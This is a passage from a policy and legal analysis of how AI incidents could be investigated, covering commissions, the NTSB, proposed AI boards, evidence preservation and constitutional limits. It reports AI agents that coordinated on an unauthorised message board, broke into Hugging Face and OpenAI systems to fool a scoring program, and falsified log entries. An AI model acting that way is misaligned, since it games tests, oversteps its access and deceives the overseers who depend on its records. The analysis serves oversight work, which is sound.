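Others have proposed different kinds of body. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants an inquiry into systemic failures that leads to regulation. Lieu (2025) favoured a House select committee that could question witnesses under oath, but its members would be politicians. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency continuing authority to obtain information about incidents. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent federal investigator, modelled on the one for aviation. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face intrusion did so with OpenAI's consent (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*).

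Congress has so far held a hearing instead of appointing a commission. On 30 September, Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee questioned METR's president, Chris Painter, who urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents. The senators did not agree on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. When Hawley opened his investigation earlier that month, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

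With the existing record, Congress could give a commission on the intrusion a fairly short mandate. The commission could ask what OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' internet access between 12 May and 21 July, why testing resumed after the incident on 5 July, and whether the company's published account left out anything important. This mandate would be much narrower than one with 22 areas of inquiry, and it would cover people and decisions as well as models.

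### Too slow for AI

The most obvious objection to a temporary commission is that AI changes within months. A commission that started on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, and worked at the Columbia board's pace would report in mid-February 2027. With the 9/11 Commission's delays, it would report in mid-2029. Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models by September 2026, so a finding about how one model behaves could be out of date before the report was published.

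Much of this delay comes before a commission starts. The Columbia board and the commissions on Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima each finished within eight months of appointment, and the Three Mile Island commission took about six and a half. Congress could avoid most of the delay before appointment by passing a law in advance that sets out who appoints an AI commission, what powers it has and what triggers it. Investigators can also publish urgent advice early. The Columbia board made its first recommendations in April 2003, about ten weeks after the accident and four months before its final report.

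Findings about an organisation also last longer than findings about a model. OpenAI will replace the models that broke into Hugging Face, but the question of why a warning in May did not reach the people who needed it in July will still apply to the models that replace them. The objection is stronger against a commission asked to recommend technical limits. Those limits would need revision almost at once, and a regulator is better placed to set them.

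### Experts with ties to the industry

People who understand frontier models well enough to investigate them have often worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Independent organisations have ties to developers too. METR, for example, needs their cooperation to study their models and could lose access if it offended them. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) finds no existing institution suited to analysing AI incidents independently. It argues that government bodies are politically fragile, universities have their own internal politics, and industry-funded bodies tend towards consensus. It proposes an independent research institute with an endowment that its donors could never take back.

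A commission's members have to be independent, but the engineers who work for them can have ties to the organization or industry under investigation, as long as someone else directs the work and checks the results. About 400 NASA engineers supported the Columbia board's 13 members, and Chevron tested Halliburton's cement. Most members of an AI commission could come from fields such as aviation safety, nuclear regulation and computer security. A few could be former AI researchers like Tanaka, who know the technology and no longer depend on the industry. Members would have to disclose their income and sell any shares in AI companies. Candidates who refused, as Kissinger did, would not serve.

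The right role for engineers from rival developers is harder to define, because they know the most but their employers would gain from a damaging report. They could run tests that others could repeat, but they should not decide who was at fault.

### Appointing a commission to put off a decision

Politicians can appoint a commission to appear active. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) found that the wish to avoid blame in the short term helped explain when British governments appointed inquiries between 1984 and 2003. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators studying AI recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it. Scripps News reports that Congress has done little to act on the recommendation.

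Governments can delay action to wait for facts even when there is no commission. In April 2026, more than two months after the Tumbler Ridge killings, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reported that a federal institute was still working out with the company exactly what it would receive. A commission with subpoena power and a deadline might have shortened that wait.

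Governments can act while a commission works. The Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010, the same month it appointed its commission, and NASA kept its remaining shuttles grounded. The United States passed its main financial reform law before the financial crisis commission reported, and Japan passed a law to create a new nuclear regulator before its commission reported. The drawback of acting first is that neither law could draw on the commission's final report. Baird wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews right away, while the commission works on the rest.

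Congress can also make a commission's recommendations harder to ignore. No member would vote to close a military base in their own district, so Congress had independent commissions draw up lists of bases to close. Under the 1990 law, once the president had approved a list, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within a fixed period. AI rules are too complicated to enact that way, but the law creating a commission could require the responsible committees to vote on its main recommendations within 90 days.

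## Permanent investigation boards and the evidence an AI failure leaves

A permanent investigation board has its staff, procedures and legal powers before a failure happens. Temporary commissions lose much of their time waiting for someone to pass a law, find members and negotiate terms, while evidence disappears. A permanent board can also keep checking after it reports whether anyone followed its advice.

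The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which began work in 1967. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They lead a staff of about 400.

### How the transportation board investigates

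An investigation starts with a call from the aircraft's operator, which must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. It must do the same for certain incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Because the rules list these events, the airline does not have to judge whether a fire was significant. The board takes calls at all hours and can send a team of specialists within hours.

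The operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all records of the flight until the board takes custody of the evidence. The operator may move wreckage only for reasons such as rescuing people or preventing further damage. The board can enter premises, copy records and issue subpoenas. It reads the recorders in its own laboratory.

Evidence can be lost even under these rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Congress responded by requiring airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours.

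The NTSB does not employ experts on every aircraft part, so it lets organisations involved in an accident join the technical work as parties. The FAA always takes part. A manufacturer can send engineers who designed the failed part, and a union can send pilots who fly the aircraft. These specialists work in groups led by NTSB investigators and help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot join. The parties may propose conclusions in writing, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

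This party system gives a manufacturer early access to facts it may later need for its defence in court. The research organisation RAND criticised this conflict of interest in a study for the board around 2000. The board's main sanction is to remove a party from an investigation. It did this to Tesla in 2018, after the company published its own claims about the cause of a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software.

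Federal law bars the use of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. In practice, the bar covers the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports. Victims can therefore use the facts in court but have to prove fault themselves. A company can help the investigators without fearing that a jury will hear the board's conclusions.

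The NTSB has already investigated a failure of machine learning. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's logs showed that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The board also criticised the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and Uber's weak safety procedures. That case involved one car and a few seconds of data, while an investigation of AI agents might have to cover hundreds of them acting together for days.

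### What the board could not do after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB had the jet's flight recorders by the next day. Six weeks later, long before finishing its investigation, it urged the FAA to keep helicopters off the helicopter's route whenever planes were using the runway concerned.

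The full investigation took a year and produced 74 findings, 50 recommendations and more than 19,000 pages of published evidence, according to the NTSB (2026). AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the recommendations were for the FAA. The helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and planes landing on one of the runways. The FAA had not moved the route after a similar near miss in 2013, and in 2023 it had refused a supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport.

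The NTSB had been recommending one safety measure since 2008, long before the crash. It wanted aircraft to carry a receiver, known as ADS-B In, that shows pilots the position of other traffic. Its investigators simulated the collision with the receiver on board and found that the jet's crew would have received warnings 59 and 35 seconds before impact. But the board cannot require anyone to install equipment. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days and may refuse them.

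Congress can overrule such a refusal, but its members disagreed about how. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required the receivers, but the bill fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. House committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. It required the FAA to draft a rule on the best locating technology and exempted business jets and small planes in some airspace, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths* (2026). The bill's sponsors said it addressed all 50 recommendations. The NTSB disputed this in a published side-by-side comparison and told the committees that it could not support the bill.

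The sponsors met with the board over the following weeks and rewrote the text. In March, the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) accepted that the new version would address the recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. The board could not vote on the bill, but its public record was detailed enough to contradict the bill's sponsors, and the victims' families used it. That record had not been enough to get the receivers installed in the 17 years before the crash.

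### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American attempt at a similar body for computing was much weaker. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board within the Department of Homeland Security. Its part-time members were government officials and security experts from private companies. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on the companies it investigated to cooperate.

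The Cyber Safety Review Board's most important report, in April 2024, was about Microsoft. The previous year, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 but later found no evidence for it. The company did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

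The Microsoft report shows that a board without subpoena power can produce severe and useful findings when the company cooperates. Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal of software to the federal government. A developer with fewer government customers might have refused.

The board's other weakness was that it existed at the executive branch's discretion. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on the board's future, but Congress did not establish the board in law. A year later, on the Trump administration's first day, the department dismissed all the board's members, which stopped their investigation of a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

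### Proposals for an AI board

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early detailed proposal for an AI investigation board. When CSET surveyed existing efforts, it found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents, both from reports by the public. It proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. CSET took the idea from transport, where investigators' findings feed into safety rules. It cited healthcare as a warning, because voluntary reporting there had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

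After the incidents of summer 2026, GovAI recommended that governments require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, and then check that the developer has made its repairs. It pointed out that European rules do not require an outside investigation.

Three bills from 2026 would create different kinds of boards. The text Senator Warner's office published in July (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. The heads of NIST, the Commerce Department and CISA would each choose at least one member, which would give the agencies a good deal of control. The board's stated purpose is to address AI risks, which is broader than investigating failures.

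Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, would create a board closer to the NTSB. The board would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, and it would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also run an anonymised system for voluntary reports of near misses. The president would appoint its five members with the Senate's consent, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

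In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board could not regulate or assign liability, and it would need the votes of a majority of its members to open an investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

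| Board | Status | Position in government | Access to evidence | What it investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Operating since 1967 | Independent agency | Subpoenas, entry to premises, custody of wreckage | Every civil aviation accident; many other transport accidents |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Lost its members in January 2025 | Inside the Department of Homeland Security | Voluntary cooperation | Significant cyber incidents that it or the department chose |
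| Markey's board | Bill | Independent agency | Subpoenas | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight |
| ROOT CAUSE Act board | Bill | Inside CISA | Rules on access to information | Major cyber incidents chosen by majority vote |

Markey's board would avoid the Cyber Safety Review Board's two main weaknesses, although protecting its Senate-confirmed members from dismissal raises a constitutional question. The ROOT CAUSE Act would give its board a basis in law but leave it inside a department that might want an embarrassing case dropped.

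Both bills focus on cyber incidents, so they fit the Hugging Face intrusion better than the false police tip or the 20 visa applications, which involved no security breach. Congress could instead define the board's scope by what a model did, using NIST's definition of a control incident. The board would then have to be selective, since OpenAI alone reportedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The NTSB has a similar problem with small aircraft. It handles over a thousand aviation accidents a year and often relies on FAA inspectors to visit the scene.

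A harder problem is that the party system relies on the board already having the evidence. Investigators can often collect the main evidence of a plane crash from the crash site, but nearly all the evidence of an AI failure is on the developer's own computers, where ordinary repairs can destroy it.

### What investigators would need from a developer

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes rules on what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. It divides the causes of incidents into those in the system (such as its training data), those in the context (such as hidden instructions on a web page), and those in the agent's reasoning (such as a misunderstood request). An agent might leak a file for any of these reasons, and investigators can't tell which from the leak alone.

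The most basic evidence is a log of what each agent read, reasoned and did. The federal guidance of October 2026 asks for logs that resist tampering, as Hoefer notes. One standard method attaches a fingerprint to each entry, calculated from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if a single character of its input changes. Anyone who altered entry 50 would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. An outside body that already held a copy of the latest fingerprint could detect the change, because the recalculated one would not match. But the method cannot detect an entry that was false when the agent made it. To detect a false entry, investigators need a second record from a source the agent does not control, such as the network it used or the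 company it contacted.

Investigators also need the exact model version. A public name is not enough, because a company can change a model's safety filters without changing the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion with its usual filters against hacking switched off for the test. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal guidance asks developers to preserve a model's weights and its training and testing environments as far as an investigation needs them.

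The test settings include the instructions, tools, network permissions, limits on time and computing power, and the program that scores the answers. Staff messages, meeting notes and approvals show who received a warning and who decided to continue, which logs of a model's behaviour cannot show.

A duty to preserve evidence is of little use if it starts only when someone discovers the incident. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of it left to examine. Companies should automatically retain logs for longer than incidents usually take to be discovered. Once staff have reason to suspect a serious failure, they should copy the affected system before repairing it.

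### Why a rerun may not repeat the failure

The NTSB's simulation worked because aircraft obey known physics, but language models are harder to replay. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw this as an obstacle to investigation because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can make the random choices repeatable, but the probabilities may still vary slightly with the hardware and the number of other requests the machine is handling, because computers round numbers as they add them. A tiny difference can change one word, and with it what the model reads and does afterwards.

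Small differences accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a 99 percent chance of repeating each one exactly. The chance of repeating the whole sequence is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the agent was exchanging messages with others, the timing of those messages matters too. Websites it visited may have changed, and the owners of systems it broke into will have repaired them.

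Investigators can still estimate how often a type of behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, an investigator has a 2 percent chance of seeing it in 20 reruns and needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95 percent chance. If a company reruns its model a few times and sees nothing wrong, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't misbehave.

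A better experiment restarts the model many times from just before the critical decision and changes one thing. If the misconduct falls sharply when the instructions are clearer, the instructions probably contributed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls such work model forensics and argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model meant to defy its developer. According to the essay, further investigation has found a benign explanation in most published cases. In Anthropic's case, however, experiments replaced a fairly innocent explanation with one of recklessness. Both outcomes are reasons to run the experiments before drawing a conclusion.

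### What the record of the Hugging Face intrusion settles

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a 91-page report written with a researcher from Redwood Research, came out the same day. Hugging Face had published its own technical account in July.

These accounts establish the outline well. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the week it examined and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of the unreleased research prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

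METR also corrected the common explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked and then fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

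METR's access was unusually good for a voluntary investigation. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the METR team back twice, for six days in all, and supplied far more data after METR pointed out gaps.

The evidence still had serious flaws. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though METR found only small and obvious examples. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and none had times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct. There was too much text for people to read, so the team analysed it with OpenAI's models, using free access worth about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of this work. METR warned that the model made errors, tended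 to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the team without their noticing.

| Evidence | What the published accounts provide | What compelled access could add |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July | Transcripts from 13 to 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems |
| Model version | The models' identities; OpenAI has kept the prototype's weights | Outside tests of the prototype and its full training history |
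| Test settings | A general description of the task and its scoring | The exact instructions and any changes OpenAI made to the standard test |
| Staff messages | OpenAI's summary of what a team saw in May | Who told whom, and why managers approved new tests on 7 July |
| Computing power | Enough to analyse the transcripts | Enough to rerun the prototype many times |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that developers can adapt the test's standard prompts and that OpenAI's report does not give the ones it used, which is an odd omission. METR says the instructions clearly limited agents to one approved method, so a permissive prompt is unlikely to explain the attack. The exact wording would still matter to anyone who wanted to rerun the test.

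METR could not test the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible for safety and preserved important evidence, but it meant that METR had to base its account of the agents' motives mainly on their written reasoning. Anthropic's mistaken first explanation in July had relied on the same kind of evidence. A board with legal powers could require supervised tests of the prototype on an isolated system.

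METR also does not know why many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at almost the same moment in the early hours of 12 July. It thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. It could have been a routine automatic limit. If a person stopped them, somebody at OpenAI may have noticed a problem a week before the company says it discovered the attack. OpenAI's system records and staff messages could probably settle this quickly, but METR had no power to demand either.

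OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, it was conscious that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate, but it stands by its findings. A board that did not need an invitation would not have to weigh this risk.

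A subpoena cannot recover evidence that has been erased. In early July OpenAI's staff replaced the shared software tool after an outage, which erased the messages agents had been leaving since May. Individual transcripts from those weeks can replace part of what was lost. METR saw one from 26 June in which an agent had found other agents' messages.

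## What the United States Constitution permits and prevents

METR could examine only what OpenAI chose to share, because no law gave it the right to demand more. Congress could give an investigator that right. It can also require frontier developers to report, since they do business across state lines and the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. The harder questions are how officials may obtain evidence, what they may make a company say in public, who may control an investigation, and how much the states may do on their own. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a reporting law for frontier AI, so lawyers must argue from cases about other industries.

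### Subpoenas from Congress

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to conduct them in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee investigating a former attorney general's failure to prosecute corruption had subpoenaed his brother, an Ohio banker, to testify. The banker ignored the subpoenas, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court reasoned that a legislature needs information to legislate wisely and that people often do not volunteer it. Congress may therefore compel evidence from private parties on any subject it could pass a law about. Several AI bills are pending, so a subpoena for the messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged in May 2026 would easily meet that test.

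The Court limited congressional investigations in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a union official, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past dealings with the Communist Party but refused to name people he believed had left it. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had never made clear what subject its questions were relevant to. It added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for exposure's sake. A mandate to find out what OpenAI's staff knew between 12 May and 21 July would therefore be easier to defend than one to investigate AI companies generally.

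*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) would give a developer little help in resisting a congressional subpoena. In that case, House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court told judges to weigh several special considerations, including whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, but only because the records belonged to a sitting president. It also repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena to enforce the law. A committee can therefore ask why OpenAI resumed testing in July if its purpose is to write a better statute, but not if its purpose is to convict someone.

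A company usually cannot sue a committee to block a subpoena, so to contest one it has to refuse to comply and risk a charge of contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in jail. The House or Senate can vote to hold a witness in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor, but the Justice Department, part of the executive branch, alone decides whether to prosecute. The House committee's investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol led to several such referrals. The department prosecuted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but declined to prosecute Trump's former chief of staff, Mark Meadows.

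Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, Senator Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. If a developer defied a subpoena in 2027, the new Congress would have to ask President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. The department might be reluctant if the company had signed the president's safety accord.

Congress can go to court without the Justice Department, but this takes time. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, about how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Backpage's chief executive refused to comply, citing the First Amendment. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue. A judge ordered him to comply that August, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in September. A subpoena issued in January 2027 and contested at the same pace would not produce documents until late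 that year. The House can also sue, but the statute that clearly authorizes such suits covers only the Senate. Either chamber could in theory detain a witness itself, as the Senate did in *McGrain*, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

A commission can avoid some of these steps. The law that created the 9/11 Commission let federal courts order witnesses to obey its subpoenas, and anyone who disobeys such an order is in contempt of the court rather than of Congress. A judge can then impose daily fines without waiting for a prosecutor.

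### Reports and inspections

Agencies have broad power to demand reports from companies, even without suspecting a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered salt producers to report in detail on how they were complying with an earlier order. The companies objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the demand because the agency had authority to make it, it was not too vague and the information was reasonably relevant. The quarterly summaries in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act should meet this test.

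The president needs a statute to impose a reporting duty. President Biden's reporting programme relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers the main public arguments against that use legally dubious, but notes that the government had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of industries important to defence, not for open-ended reporting. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime intruded on American business owners and workers. Congress's 2019 renewal of the Act also ran only until September 2025. A law written for AI reporting would avoid these doubts.

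The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they were punished for refusing. An AI law should therefore let developers seek such a review before they face a penalty for withholding records.

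Entering the company's offices is more intrusive. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, although they can get one without suspecting a violation. The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where owners should expect inspections. In *Patel*, it said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

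The SAFE AI Act's proposal to place government evaluators inside AI companies would test that exception. The government could argue that a company training such dangerous technology under a detailed federal law should expect inspectors, as a mine owner does. The company could reply that the federal government has barely regulated AI, and that reading staff messages every day is far more intrusive than checking a mine. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring a warrant or a quick hearing whenever a company objected, and by making the company preserve the evidence in the meantime.

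### Records that incriminate the company

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that this protection does not extend to companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee. OpenAI therefore could not withhold its logs or refuse to file an incident report on the ground that these might incriminate the company.

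A developer's engineers could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Congress can compel them to testify by granting immunity, which requires a court order and, for a committee, a two-thirds vote of its members. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness.

Giving a witness immunity can ruin a later prosecution. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. A commission that wanted a full account from the people who handled the warnings at OpenAI might have to put getting that account ahead of convicting them.

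### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Few laws survive this test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly designed to do so.

The Supreme Court set a more lenient test for facts about a business's own services in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require that disclosure, holding that a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a business's terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing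 deception, such as protecting health.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court refused because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

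*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI reporting. California required large social media companies to tell its attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state published their answers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, found the reporting requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

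A developer challenging SB 53 would probably rely on *X Corp.*, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges in California. It could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion about the future rather than a fact, on a subject where experts disagree and voters have strong views. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes a similar claim by Elon Musk's xAI, which sued in April 2026 to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI argued, among other things, that the law's disclosure requirements compelled it to speak.

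California could answer that SB 53 requires a developer to report on the safety of its own product, not on which political opinions it tolerates. The developer also chooses its own methods and thresholds. Governments have long required makers of drugs and chemicals to report the results of their safety tests, and nobody regards a list of side effects as a political statement. I think California has the better argument on test results, but its argument is weaker where a developer must say publicly how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

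Reports that only officials see and that contain only facts are constitutionally safer. The date of an incident, the model involved and the share of computing power that ran without human direction are the kind of information agencies were collecting long before *Morton Salt*. But confidentiality alone may not be enough. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Although the state promised to keep the assessments confidential, the court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because companies had to write down opinions about harm and the state was in effect using the companies to restrict lawful content.

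Congress could reduce the risk by separating facts from judgements. A developer would report counts, dates and test results, and a licensed verifier would give its own opinion on whether the safeguards were adequate. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act's July text judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement is very contestable, but the company would not have to make it in public.

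### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as property. Pesticide makers had to send the Environmental Protection Agency their safety data before they could sell a product. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets in that data would stay confidential. The Supreme Court held that the agency might owe Monsanto compensation if it disclosed data submitted in those years. The agency owed nothing for data submitted after a new law in 1978 allowed disclosure, because Monsanto had knowingly accepted those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides.

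An AI law should state from the start what officials may publish and which other agencies may see the reports. If Congress promised secrecy and later withdrew the promise, it might have to pay for disclosing the older filings.

Advance warning of disclosure may not always defeat a takings claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for a grower's property. A developer could argue the same about offering an AI model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies knew the terms. The government would reply that a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon is a dangerous product, more like a pesticide than like raisins.

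The redactions that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act allow avoid most of this dispute. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also let the Commerce Secretary remove trade secrets when publishing a final emergency order against a model, but the secretary would have to describe and justify each redaction. Laws that require publication of technical details are riskier. In December 2025, xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law took its trade secrets.

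### Who may investigate and who may enforce

Congress can choose the members of a commission that investigates, but not of one that enforces the law. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), after congressional leaders had chosen four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members. The Court held that a commission appointed this way could gather and publish information, as a congressional committee can. It could not write binding rules or sue people who broke the law, because the Constitution reserves those tasks for officers appointed by the president, a department head or a court.

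Congress also cannot reserve for itself the power to fire an official who enforces the law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court ruled that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, could not decide which federal programmes to cut, because Congress can remove that official from office. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it gives the Comptroller General only reporting duties.

Congressional leaders could choose all the members of a commission on the Hugging Face intrusion. The commission could hold hearings, use subpoenas and publish its findings, but it could not fine OpenAI or order the company to change its tests. If it found evidence of a crime, it would have to pass that evidence to prosecutors, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did.

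### Firing the investigators

A permanent board inside the executive branch has a different weakness, because the president may be able to dismiss its members. For ninety years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court allowed it to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without good cause. President Trump fired two commissioners in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

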